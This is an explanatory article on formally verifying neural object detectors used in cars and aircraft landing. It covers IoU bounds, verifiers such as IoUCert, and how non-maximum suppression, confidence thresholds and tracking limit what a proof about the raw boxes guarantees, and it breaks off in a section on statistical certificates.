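# Verifying object detectors together with suppression, tracking and sensor fusion

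## How does a detector's output become a decision?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a class (such as car, pedestrian or runway) and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and drones use detectors to find objects around them, and aviation researchers are studying them for automatic landing. Like other neural networks, a detector can fail on an image that looks the same to a person as one it handles correctly. Neural network verification is the attempt to rule out such failures by mathematical proof. The field developed around image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, and most of its results still concern one network and one image at a time.

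Before a vehicle acts on the network's boxes, other programs discard most of them, link the rest from image to image, combine them with data from radar or lidar (ranging by laser), and pass a list of objects to the component that plans the vehicle's motion. Any of these steps can remove a mistake the network made or introduce a new one, so the value of a proof about the network depends on what the later steps do with its output.

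### A stopped vehicle ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a vehicle stopped 80 metres ahead in its lane. The car's camera takes 30 images, or frames, per second, so the car travels about 67 centimetres between frames.

For every frame, the detector computes a set of candidate detections. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write a detection as a triple (b, c, s), where b gives the position, width and height of the box, c is a class from a fixed list, and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. There are far more candidates than objects. The original YOLO detector of 2016 divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes for each cell, so it produced 98 boxes even for an empty road. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a cut-down version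 of a later detector, YOLOv2, as a test problem. This network takes an image of only 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in all.

For the stopped vehicle, a few of the candidates might look like this (the values are invented, and positions are in pixels):

| Box | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 604 | 322 | 704 | 402 | car | 0.91 |
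| B | 612 | 318 | 712 | 398 | car | 0.84 |
| C | 596 | 326 | 690 | 404 | car | 0.62 |
| D | 930 | 300 | 960 | 380 | pedestrian | 0.55 |
| E | 610 | 330 | 660 | 400 | truck | 0.21 |

Boxes A, B and C all surround the stopped vehicle. Box D surrounds a signpost.

The system first discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.3 removes box E and the hundreds of low-scoring boxes that the table leaves out. Three boxes for one vehicle remain, and the system needs a measure of overlap to recognise them as duplicates.

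That measure is Intersection over Union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a vehicle's true box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 6,400 = 9,600, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33. A given shift lowers the IoU more for smaller objects. For a distant vehicle of 30 by 24 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.2.

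Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this ratio to keep the highest-scoring box and delete boxes of the same class that overlap it too much. Box A has an IoU of 0.78 with B and 0.74 with C, so with a typical threshold NMS keeps A and deletes B and C. Some detectors do not use NMS. Gammelli and colleagues describe DETR, a 2020 detector that predicts a fixed-size set of boxes directly, and *YOLO26* (2026) analyses a more recent design.

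The two remaining detections, the vehicle and the "pedestrian" on the signpost, go to the tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes detection as only the first half of a self-driving car's visual perception, with tracking as the second. A track is the system's record of one object over time, including its estimated position and velocity. In each frame, the tracker predicts where every tracked object should be, looks for a detection nearby, and uses it to correct the estimate. Trackers usually do this prediction and correction with a Kalman filter. They create a track only after several frames of detections, so if the signpost produces a box in only one frame, it never becomes a track. They also keep a track for a while after its detections stop.

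The tracker also provides information about motion, since a single frame of a car in a lane does not show whether the car is moving. The tracker uses a series of positions to determine that the vehicle ahead has stopped, and the decision to brake depends on that result.

Sensor fusion then combines the camera's estimate with those of other sensors. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, while radar measures distance well and sideways position less well, so together they can place the stopped vehicle more accurately than either could alone. In this example fusion comes after tracking, but other designs merge the raw measurements, or intermediate features inside a network, before any box exists.

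The planner comes last. It receives the list of objects and computes a path and a speed. It need not run at the speed of the camera. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose detector and tracker run at about 30 cycles per second and whose planner runs at about 10. A car with the same rates would plan once every three frames. If its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second each second, the car needs about 33 metres to stop, which leaves 47 metres, or some 70 frames, before it has to start braking. Each frame without a detection uses up 67 centimetres of that margin, and 70 in a row use up all of it.

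Some manufacturers and laboratories now replace these separate stages with a single model trained to go from sensor data to driving commands, and such a system may have no list of boxes to inspect. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the same functions must still exist somewhere inside the model. It is still easiest to ask how much a property of the detector matters in a staged design, because the detector has its own output.

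### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a frame in which the system does not report a real object (a false negative). A false alarm is a reported object that does not exist (a false positive), like the pedestrian on the signpost. Both definitions depend on how closely a box must fit the object. Usually, the IoU between the reported box and a box that a person has drawn around the object must be above some threshold, often 0.5.

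This rule can count one misplaced box as two errors. Under a threshold of 0.5, the earlier box that sits 50 pixels too far to the right, with an IoU of 0.33, makes the frame a miss because no box matches the vehicle, and also a false alarm because the box matches no object. Yet a planner that received this box would probably brake. Whether the box should count as an error at all depends on what the rest of the system does with a misplaced obstacle.

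The class label raises a similar difficulty. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of error in logical form. Misdetection occurs when some real object has no reported box with sufficient IoU, whatever the label. Misclassification occurs when some real object has no box that is right in both place and class, so every misdetection is also a misclassification. Overdetection occurs when some reported box corresponds to no real object of its class. Reporting too few boxes also counts as both misdetection and misclassification, and reporting too many counts as overdetection. If the detector draws a perfect box around the stopped car but labels it "truck", this is a misclassification and an overdetection but not a misdetection. The wrong label may hardly matter for emergency braking, but it could matter a good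 deal for predicting what a moving object will do next.

### What a verifier proves about a classifier

For a classifier the question is much tidier. The network computes one number for each class, and its label is the class with the highest number. Let x* be an image to which the network gives the right label, and let ε be a small distance. The property to prove is:

for every image x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, label(x) = label(x*).

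The double bars stand for the distance between two images. A common choice is the largest change in any single pixel value, so a small ε lets all pixels become slightly lighter or darker at once, each independently of the others. This requirement is an example of local robustness, which means that the output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set around a given input. The set can also be defined in other ways, and the ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of an image of a car and all rotations of it by up to 5 degrees.

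The set contains too many images to test one by one. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels. If each pixel's value may rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, there can be about 10³⁷⁴ different images, and camera frames have far more pixels.

A verifier avoids the enumeration by calculating with whole ranges of values. For each rival class, it takes the correct class's number minus the rival's, called the margin, and tries to show that this margin cannot become negative anywhere in the set. Suppose one margin in a toy network equals 2a − b, and the permitted changes to the image let a vary between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The margin is then at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, so that rival class cannot win for any image in the set.

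In a real network the ranges pass through many layers and tend to become too wide. For example, a − a is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two occurrences of a as if they could vary separately. When the ranges are too wide to give an answer, the verifier can divide the set of images into smaller pieces and check each one, which takes more computing time. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (a specific image in the set that gets a different label), or no answer.

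*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary for judging such tools. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. The annual verifier competition's scoring reflects these priorities. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

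A tester runs the network on chosen images, perhaps searching for the changes most likely to fool it, and looks for failures. Any failure found is real, but if none is found, the property may still be false, because the search covered only some of the set. According to the ISO/IEC standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. Proof is also far slower. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) note in *IoUCert* that ordinary tests get through thousands of images in milliseconds, while complete verification can take minutes for one image. They verified their detectors on 50 images per dataset.

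A verifier's "sound" guarantee applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the computer in a car rounds every intermediate result, and the outcome can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the network as it ran. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, they do not show that ordinary networks often violate their proofs. They do show that even the classifier's guarantee covers a mathematical model of the deployed program rather than the program itself.

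### Why the question changes for a detector

A classifier outputs only a label, so it is fairly clear what "the label stays the same" requires. A detector outputs a set of boxes, and the number of boxes can change when the image changes slightly. Researchers differ on which changes are acceptable. The YOLO problem in the verification competition counts as verified if at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above a threshold. This condition applies to the network's raw output, before NMS, and an extra box around a nonexistent pedestrian would not violate it. Brückner and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires exactly one box after post-processing, with the right class and a sufficient class score and IoU. However, they consider only images with a single object and leave the interactions of several objects under NMS for future work. Both properties are called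 robustness, but a detector could satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

Unlike a classifier, a detector can also fail by putting the box in the wrong place. In one of Brückner and colleagues' examples, a detector draws a box around a runway with an IoU of 0.89. After a small perturbation of the image, it still outputs a box, but the IoU falls to 0.11. This output would pass a check that covered only whether the detector had found a runway, but an aircraft that used the box to estimate its position would get the position wrong.

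Time makes the largest difference. Suppose a verifier has proved that the detector finds the stopped vehicle in frame 40 for every permitted change to the pixels. In frame 41 the car is 67 centimetres closer, every outline has moved a little, and the image may be well outside the set the proof covered. ISO/IEC's standard lists this as a drawback of local robustness, because the guarantee applies only to the sample that was verified. Engineers also cannot prove the property in advance for every frame of a drive, because they do not have those frames yet.

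Suppose the verifier has found a counterexample for frame 40, an almost identical image in which the detector misses the vehicle. If that image occurs but the detector finds the vehicle in the surrounding frames, the tracker will probably carry the existing track across the gap and the car will brake as it would have anyway. If the detector misses the vehicle in all 70 frames, the car may hit it, even though the verifier's result for frame 40 is the same.

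The later stages can also introduce errors. When two stopped vehicles are so close that their boxes overlap heavily, NMS may delete one of the two correct boxes, so the planner receives only one vehicle. A false alarm that persists long enough to become a track can remain on the planner's list after the detector has stopped producing it. The list of objects can therefore be wrong even when a proof about the boxes is correct, and a proven weakness in the boxes may not affect the list. Under what conditions does a property of the output for one image determine, or at least predict, how the whole system behaves?

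## What have formal verifiers proved about the boxes a network predicts?

For some detectors and some images, formal verifiers have proved that the predicted box stays close to the true one under every small change of a specified kind to the image. Nearly all of these proofs are for images with a single object. Before 2025, researchers could verify only small networks that were built for the purpose and output one box. By March 2026, they could verify versions of the well-known detectors SSD (2016) and YOLOv3 (2018).

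### From pixels to coordinates

A verifier can turn ranges for the pixels into ranges for box coordinates, just as it does for class scores. If the network outputs the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, the verifier computes an interval for each edge. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, call these four intervals an extended bounding box. They include every box the network could output for any permitted image, and usually some boxes it could not.

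The number of impossible boxes depends on the method. Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, so it makes the error described earlier for a − a. CROWN, a more precise method, expresses the limits of each output as weighted sums of the pixel values, so contributions from the same pixel can cancel. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, plain IBP never gave coordinate ranges narrow enough to prove anything about a box, while CROWN often did.

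### From coordinates to IoU

The verifier must prove that the IoU between the predicted box and the true box stays above a threshold for every permitted image. The true box is fixed, because a little noise or a change in lighting doesn't move the object. The verifier therefore has to find the lowest IoU of any box within the four intervals.

The simplest way to find it is to apply the rules for ranges to each arithmetic operation in the IoU formula. Suppose the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10], written as left, top, right, bottom. The predicted box has the correct left, top and bottom edges, but its right edge r may lie anywhere between 8 and 12. The calculation then goes as follows:

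- The predicted box has an area of 10 × r, which is between 80 and 120.
- The two boxes share an area of 10 × r, or 100 if r is greater than 10. This is between 80 and 100.
- Together they cover 100 plus the predicted area minus the shared area. The lowest value is 100 + 80 − 100 = 80, and the highest is 100 + 120 − 80 = 140.
- The IoU is then between 80/140 = 0.57 and 100/80 = 1.25.

The upper bound of 1.25 is impossible because an IoU cannot exceed 1. The calculation produces it by using r = 12 for the shared area and r = 8 for the predicted area, although the box has only one right edge. The lower bound is too low because the calculation uses r = 8 for the shared area and r = 12 for the predicted area. The IoU is actually 0.8 at r = 8, rises to 1 at r = 10 and falls to 0.83 at r = 12, so the exact range is 0.8 to 1. If the system requires an IoU of at least 0.7, a verifier can prove the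 property with the exact range but not with the loose one, even though the network and its coordinate ranges are the same in both cases.

Cohen and colleagues showed how to calculate the exact range of the IoU. The IoU rises as any edge of the predicted box moves towards the corresponding true edge and falls as it moves away, wherever the other three edges are. To find the highest IoU, the verifier places each edge on the true edge, or as close to it as its interval allows. The lowest IoU occurs when every edge is at one end of its interval, so the verifier has at most 16 boxes to check. If the intervals are so wide that the right edge could lie to the left of the left edge, the lowest IoU is zero.

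A verifier can also make up for the loose formula by dividing the problem into smaller pieces, which takes more computing time. With r between 8 and 10, the loose formula gives a lowest IoU of 0.67, which is still too low to prove the property. For the pieces 8 to 9, 9 to 10 and 10 to 12, it gives 0.73, 0.82 and 0.83, and together these prove the property.

### Small networks and a runway

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA wanted to verify a detector that helps an aircraft find its position during landing. They used LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of aerial images of runways as seen on approach. Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues released it in 2023, and it has since become the standard test case for this kind of verification.

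They took 40 synthetic images from LARD of an approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles. Their network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and it output only the four coordinates of one box. They required an IoU of at least 0.5 under three kinds of change to the image. White noise lets every pixel vary independently by up to ε, a brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same number.

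With white noise of up to 0.0004 and CROWN for the coordinates, the loose IoU formula proved 25% of the boxes stable and the exact formula proved 97.2%. At 0.0008, they proved 0% and 27.8%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so even the exact formula left most boxes unproved at noise well below one level. The method worked better for brightness, where the exact formula still proved 66.7% at a change of 0.008.

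The results also varied along the approach. Under a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. This is a lower bound, so it does not prove that any permitted image produces such a bad box. Cohen and colleagues still treat it as a design flaw. They leave open the distance at which a landing system should require a stable box and the IoU it should require.

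They also made an early attempt to verify the detector together with a second network, which in their intended landing system receives the part of the image inside the box and locates the four corners of the runway. Another team had already verified a network for a similar task, so Cohen and colleagues combined the two sets of results by taking the smaller tolerance. Their detector passed verification on every image with white noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the second network did so only up to 1 × 10⁻⁸. The tolerance for the pair was therefore 1 × 10⁻⁸, and a better proof for the detector would not have raised it. Even this figure is optimistic, because a box that moves within its permitted range gives the second network a different crop, which the separate proof did not cover. Cohen and colleagues call the combination naive. A later version of their work, VerifIoU, appeared at the Digital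 Avionics Systems Conference in 2025.

Elboher and colleagues, working independently in the same year, left the verifier alone and changed the network. Most verifiers cannot handle division, so they replaced the condition IoU > τ with an equivalent one:

shared area − τ × combined area > 0.

They then added layers to the end of the detector that calculate the left-hand side. An existing verifier can treat this number like the margin of a classifier and try to show that it never becomes negative. In the example above, with τ = 0.7, its lowest value is 80 − 0.7 × 100 = 10, so the property holds. They checked the class label separately and required both checks to pass.

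This method can find counterexamples, which calculating IoU limits alone cannot do. On images of handwritten digits, it proved 183 of 680 cases safe, found counterexamples in 240 and left 257 undecided. The best version of Cohen and colleagues' method in the comparison proved 240 safe and found no counterexamples. On LARD, the new method proved 135 cases safe and found 259 counterexamples, while the older one proved 263 safe. (The paper's text gives the number of LARD cases solved as 434, but the figures in its table add up to 394.) The new method therefore decided more cases but proved fewer safe. It also took a few seconds per case, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the older one. The comparison left out the CROWN version of the older method, which was the strongest in Cohen and colleagues' own tests.

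Elboher and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the detector's original accuracy, because a low number of proofs can reflect poorly fitting boxes as well as a sensitive network. Their LARD network had an average IoU of only 0.52 on ordinary images, barely above the required 0.5, so many boxes probably needed little or no disturbance to fail. Their traffic-sign detector, with an average IoU of 0.73, shows the same effect. When no pixel changed by more than 0.0001, the verifier proved all 100 images safe at a required IoU of 0.5, 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. Many of the original boxes probably already had an IoU close to or below 0.7, which explains the drop better than such tiny changes do.

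Both groups worked with networks that always output exactly one box. Such a network cannot report too many or too few objects, and it does not need confidence thresholds or NMS. Cohen and colleagues left NMS and YOLO to future work, and Elboher and colleagues did the same with post-processing and images of several objects.

### Verifying SSD and YOLO

SSD and the older YOLO detectors do not output the edges of a box directly. They begin with a fixed set of rectangles, called anchor boxes, and the network predicts how to shift and resize each one. In YOLOv2, for example, the horizontal centre and the width of a box are

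centre = (σ(o₀) + p₀) × s and width = p₂ × exp(o₂) × s,

where o₀ and o₂ are raw outputs of the network, p₀ and p₂ describe the anchor, s converts grid cells into pixels, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The left and right edges are then the centre minus and plus half the width.

This conversion causes problems for methods that work with edges. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 horizontally, the predicted centre lies between 4 and 6, the predicted width lies between 8 and 10, and the top and bottom edges are correct. The left edge is then between −1 and 2, and the right edge between 8 and 11. If the verifier treats these two ranges as independent, it has to consider a box from 2 to 8, which has an IoU of 0.6. The network can't predict that box, because it is only 6 wide and the predicted width is at least 8. The lowest IoU that a real prediction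 can have is 0.8. If the required IoU is 0.7, the proof fails even though every possible prediction meets the requirement.

IoUCert, a method by Brückner and colleagues, still searches for the worst position of the edges, but it keeps them connected by using the ranges for centre and width as constraints. In the example, left plus right must be between 8 and 12, and right minus left must be between 8 and 10. Converting the raw outputs to centre and width loses nothing, because each formula always rises with the raw output, so a range for one corresponds exactly to a range for the other.

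The verifier must then find the lowest and highest IoU under these constraints. Brückner and colleagues show that it only needs to check 13 points in the horizontal direction: the four corners of the permitted region, eight points where its borders can meet a true edge, and the point where both edges match the true ones. Another 13 points in the vertical direction bring the total to 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The verifier discards those that violate a constraint and calculates the IoU of the rest.

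A detector with many boxes also needs a rule for choosing among them. IoUCert assumes that the system uses the box with the highest confidence score. However, the scores are ranges too, so more than one box might have the highest score. For example, if one box has a score between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be higher. IoUCert checks every box that might have the highest score. If all of them have the right class, a sufficient score and a sufficient IoU, the image is robust. If all of them fail, it is not. In any other case, the verifier divides the problem and tries again.

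Brückner and colleagues tested SSD and two sizes of YOLOv3 on LARD, and a small YOLOv2 on everyday photographs. For each model they chose 50 images that it already handled correctly. These are some of their results for changes in brightness:

| Model and image size | Brightness change | Robust | Not robust | Timeout | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 731 |
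| SSD, 128 × 128 | 0.3 | 9 | 41 | 0 | 458 |
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 0.5 | 0 | 47 | 3 | 222 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | 0.1 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | 0.3 | 28 | 22 | 0 | 39 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | 0.5 | 4 | 46 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 0.5 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 90 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 191 |
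| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 0.3 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 381 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 593 |

The verifier reached an answer for almost every image, which is a large advance on 2024. The advance is more in the structure of the detectors verified than in their size, since YOLOv3 has 8.7 million parameters and SSD has 11.3 million, while Elboher and colleagues' LARD network had 16.9 million. YOLOv3 also did well on motion blur, which matters for a camera on a moving aircraft or car. Under the strongest horizontal blur tested, the verifier proved 49 of 50 of the larger images robust.

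The brightness figures cover a much simpler kind of change than the white-noise figures from 2024, so the two aren't directly comparable, although the brightness figures look far better. A brightness change has one degree of freedom, since every pixel moves by the same amount, while white noise on a 128 by 128 colour image has 49,152, all of which an attacker or a faulty sensor can vary. Contrast and motion blur, the other changes in these experiments, also alter the whole image according to a simple rule, so the proofs give little assurance about a sticker on the runway or a patch of glare.

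The larger YOLOv3 had a mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, of 98.8% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 86.6% for the smaller one. Yet it was proved robust on fewer images at brightness changes of 0.3 and 0.5. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to which of these two detectors better withstands a change in brightness.

### How much the network had to change

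The new IoU calculation contributed little to these results. Brückner and colleagues also ran their verifier with Cohen and colleagues' way of calculating the IoU range. Their own ranges were more than 50% tighter on average, but the total time was about the same. For SSD with a brightness change of 0.1, verification took 731 seconds per image with the new calculation and 739 with the old one. The new calculation takes longer each time, and with the old one the verifier makes up for the looser ranges by dividing the problem into a few more pieces, as in the example with the right edge.

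Changing the networks made a much bigger difference. Detectors usually shrink an image as it passes through the layers by keeping the largest value in each small patch, a step called max pooling. Brückner and colleagues used the average of each patch instead. An average is a weighted sum, which the verifier can represent exactly, but it has to approximate a maximum. For the smaller YOLOv3 and a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier proved the version with averages robust on all 50 images, taking a mean of 56 seconds per image. With max pooling, it proved only 15 images robust, found 2 that were not, and ran out of time on the other 33 after half an hour each. Accuracy hardly changed (86.6% with averages and 86.9% with max pooling), so an engineer designing a new detector may readily accept the substitution. But the proof does not apply to a detector already trained with max pooling.

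The image size is a more serious limit. At 64 by 64 pixels, a distant runway almost disappears, and Brückner and colleagues cropped the LARD images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. This removes the most distant views, and Cohen and colleagues' network had its lowest guaranteed IoU on distant runways. Similarly, the stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead of a car may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a full camera image, and reducing that image to 128 by 128 would leave very little of the vehicle.

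According to Brückner and colleagues, current verifiers still have difficulty with newer detectors that use attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, or that work without anchor boxes. Engineers who want a proof may therefore have to choose an older type of detector.

Two other groups published verifiers for detectors in 2025. Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza used ImageStars, which represent a whole set of images at once, and Nirala and Sarkar applied interval bounds without subdivision to runway detection with YOLO. Brückner and colleagues, a competing group, write that both were tested only on toy models and do not scale to realistic detectors, though Nirala and Sarkar's method would normally leave more cases undecided because it lacks subdivision. Statistical methods can cover the full YOLO pipeline, but they give a weaker guarantee.

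### The competition's detector problems

The annual verifier competition independently tests how well general-purpose tools handle detectors. Its main detector problem uses the small YOLOv2 network from the table above, whose designers trained it on deliberately disturbed images to make it more robust. The 2026 edition had 72 test cases for this network and moved the problem into the regular track. A problem needs votes from at least half of the participating teams to enter that track, so more teams now seem willing to attempt a detector. A separate traffic-sign problem based on YOLO has 39 cases, but only two input quantities vary, and Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of what it tests.

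Brückner and colleagues criticise these problems for covering only specific anchor boxes and class predictions, not the whole detection pipeline. The description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* largely supports this criticism, although "specific" may be too strong, because the property accepts any box that still predicts the same object. The property applies before NMS, and it sets no minimum IoU, so a tool can solve the problem without proving that the box is in the right place. Brückner and colleagues' results for YOLOv2 show that a verifier can solve the harder problem for the same network, at least for images with one object.

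The competition also gives some idea of how far to trust a published proof about a detector, which depends on the verifier's code as well as the mathematics behind it. Across all problems in the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, which Elboher and colleagues had used. They counted 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

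### The boxes that the proof ignores

IoUCert covers more of the pipeline than the competition does, but it replaces NMS with a rule that keeps only the top-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because any reasonable post-processing keeps that box. They are right that the top box survives, but the rule also deletes every other box, which NMS does not do.

Suppose that for some slightly brighter image the network correctly predicts the runway with a score of 0.9, but also predicts a second runway in a nearby field with a score of 0.6. The two boxes do not overlap, so NMS would keep both, and the output would fail the earlier requirement of exactly one box. IoUCert checks only the box with the score of 0.9 and reports the image as robust. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that keeping one box can turn an incorrect output into a correct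 one. Their proofs therefore rule out a missing or misplaced top box, but not a false alarm elsewhere in the image.

A proof about the top-scoring box matches what a landing system does if the system expects one runway and follows only that box. A car has to respond to every vehicle and pedestrian in view, so it also depends on boxes that the proof does not cover.

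## What do confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression change, and can a guarantee pass through them?

Confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression determine which of the network's boxes reach the rest of the vehicle. Both apply hard cut-offs, so a tiny change in a score can remove a good final box or replace it with a worse one. A proof about the network's raw boxes may therefore not hold for the final list. A guarantee can cover the final list, but for full-sized detectors researchers have achieved this only by changing the detector or by using statistical guarantees, which cover most random disturbances of an image.

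### How suppression works

NMS has two settings, the confidence threshold and a suppression threshold for overlap. The standard version works as follows:

1. Discard every box whose score is below the confidence threshold.
2. Take the box with the highest remaining score and add it to the final list.
3. Delete every remaining box of the same class whose IoU with that box is at or above the suppression threshold.
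4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain.

Engineers choose both thresholds by hand. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.25 and a suppression threshold of 0.45, which are common values for YOLO. Brückner and colleagues use 0.15 and 0.5 for their SSD detector.

Most detectors need NMS because they are trained to predict several boxes around the same object, which improves accuracy but leaves duplicates. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) reports results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs from the public COCO dataset. Its mean average precision was 40.8% with standard NMS and 13.6% when the duplicates were kept.

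Gilg and colleagues also point out that NMS assumes that boxes with a large overlap show the same object and that a higher score means a better box. Either assumption can be wrong, because two parked cars can overlap in the image, and the box with the higher score may fit the object less well.

### Small changes with large effects

Suppose box A matches an object exactly and scores 0.80, while box B covers only the left 60% of the object and scores 0.78. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.6, which is above the suppression threshold of 0.45, so NMS keeps A and deletes B. The final box has an IoU of 1 with the object.

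Now suppose a little noise in the image changes the scores to 0.77 for A and 0.79 for B. NMS keeps B and deletes A. The final IoU falls from 1 to 0.6, although neither box has moved and neither score has changed by more than 0.03. If the system requires an IoU of 0.7, the object counts as missed and box B counts as a false alarm.

A one-pixel movement can have a similar effect. Suppose two neighbouring vehicles have boxes 100 pixels wide and 80 high, level with each other in the image. If one box is 38 pixels to the right of the other, their IoU is 62/138 = 0.449 and NMS keeps both. At 37 pixels the IoU is 63/137 = 0.460, and NMS deletes the box with the lower score, so one of the vehicles is missing from the output.

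The order of the scores can also change the number of final boxes. Suppose three boxes of this size stand in a row, each 30 pixels to the right of the one before. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.54, but the left and right boxes have an IoU of only 0.25. If the left box has the highest score, NMS keeps it, deletes the middle box and also keeps the right box. If the middle box has the highest score, NMS deletes the other two.

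Because of these jumps, a proof about one raw box may not carry over to the final list. In the example with A and B, a verifier might prove that A always fits the object exactly and always scores at least 0.77. The verification competition's YOLO property, which requires at least one raw box to keep predicting the object, would then hold. Yet the pipeline would output B instead of A for some of the permitted images. To prove a property of the final list, a verifier must also consider every box that might delete A.

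When two scores almost tie, rounding alone may decide which ranks higher. Ladner and colleagues describe a related problem with counterexamples in the 2026 competition. The organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment and put those that broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category, because such borderline results can depend on how a computer executes the network. Likewise, NMS could order two nearly tied scores differently on the verifier's computer and in the car.

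### Large changes with no effect

NMS can also hide large changes in the network's output. In the original example, the score of box B could fall from 0.78 to 0.30, or B could move to any position where its IoU with A is at least 0.45, and the final list would still contain only A. Some versions of YOLO output 25,200 boxes for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Most of these boxes have very low scores and could move anywhere in the image without changing the final list, as long as their scores stayed below the confidence threshold.

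Duplicates also serve as backups. If A's score dropped to 0.1, another box in nearly the same position could take its place. A verifier that required every raw output to stay almost constant would therefore reject some detectors whose final output never changes.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

A lower confidence threshold finds more real objects but lets through more false alarms. Suppose a set of test images contains 10 objects, and a detector gives these (invented) results:

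| Confidence threshold | Objects found | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls. Mean average precision is the average of this number over all classes and, in some versions, also over required IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95.

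A vehicle, however, runs with one threshold, and average precision does not show how the detector performs there because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave average precision unchanged, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector would report almost nothing. Scores are not reliable probabilities either. In Gilg and colleagues' test of Faster R-CNN with standard NMS, the scores differed from the actual share of correct boxes by 7.8 percentage points on average. An engineer therefore has to measure misses and false alarms at the threshold the vehicle will use.

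A guarantee proved at one confidence threshold can also hold at others. NMS processes boxes from the highest score down, so raising the threshold only removes the lowest-scoring boxes from the final list and never changes which higher-scoring boxes survive. If a correct box is always on the list at a threshold of 0.5, it is also there at 0.25, but a guarantee for 0.25 may fail at 0.5. The reverse is true of a guarantee against false alarms, which carries over from a lower threshold to a higher one.

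### A statistical certificate for the full pipeline

Liu and colleagues developed a method for full-sized YOLO detectors that covers every step from the image to the final list of boxes. It addresses what they call object disappearance, which occurs when no final box has both the right class and a sufficient IoU with the true box.

The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that, with a given confidence, a property holds for at least a given share of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. In the main experiments, these inputs are copies of one image with every pixel value shifted by a random amount within a small limit.

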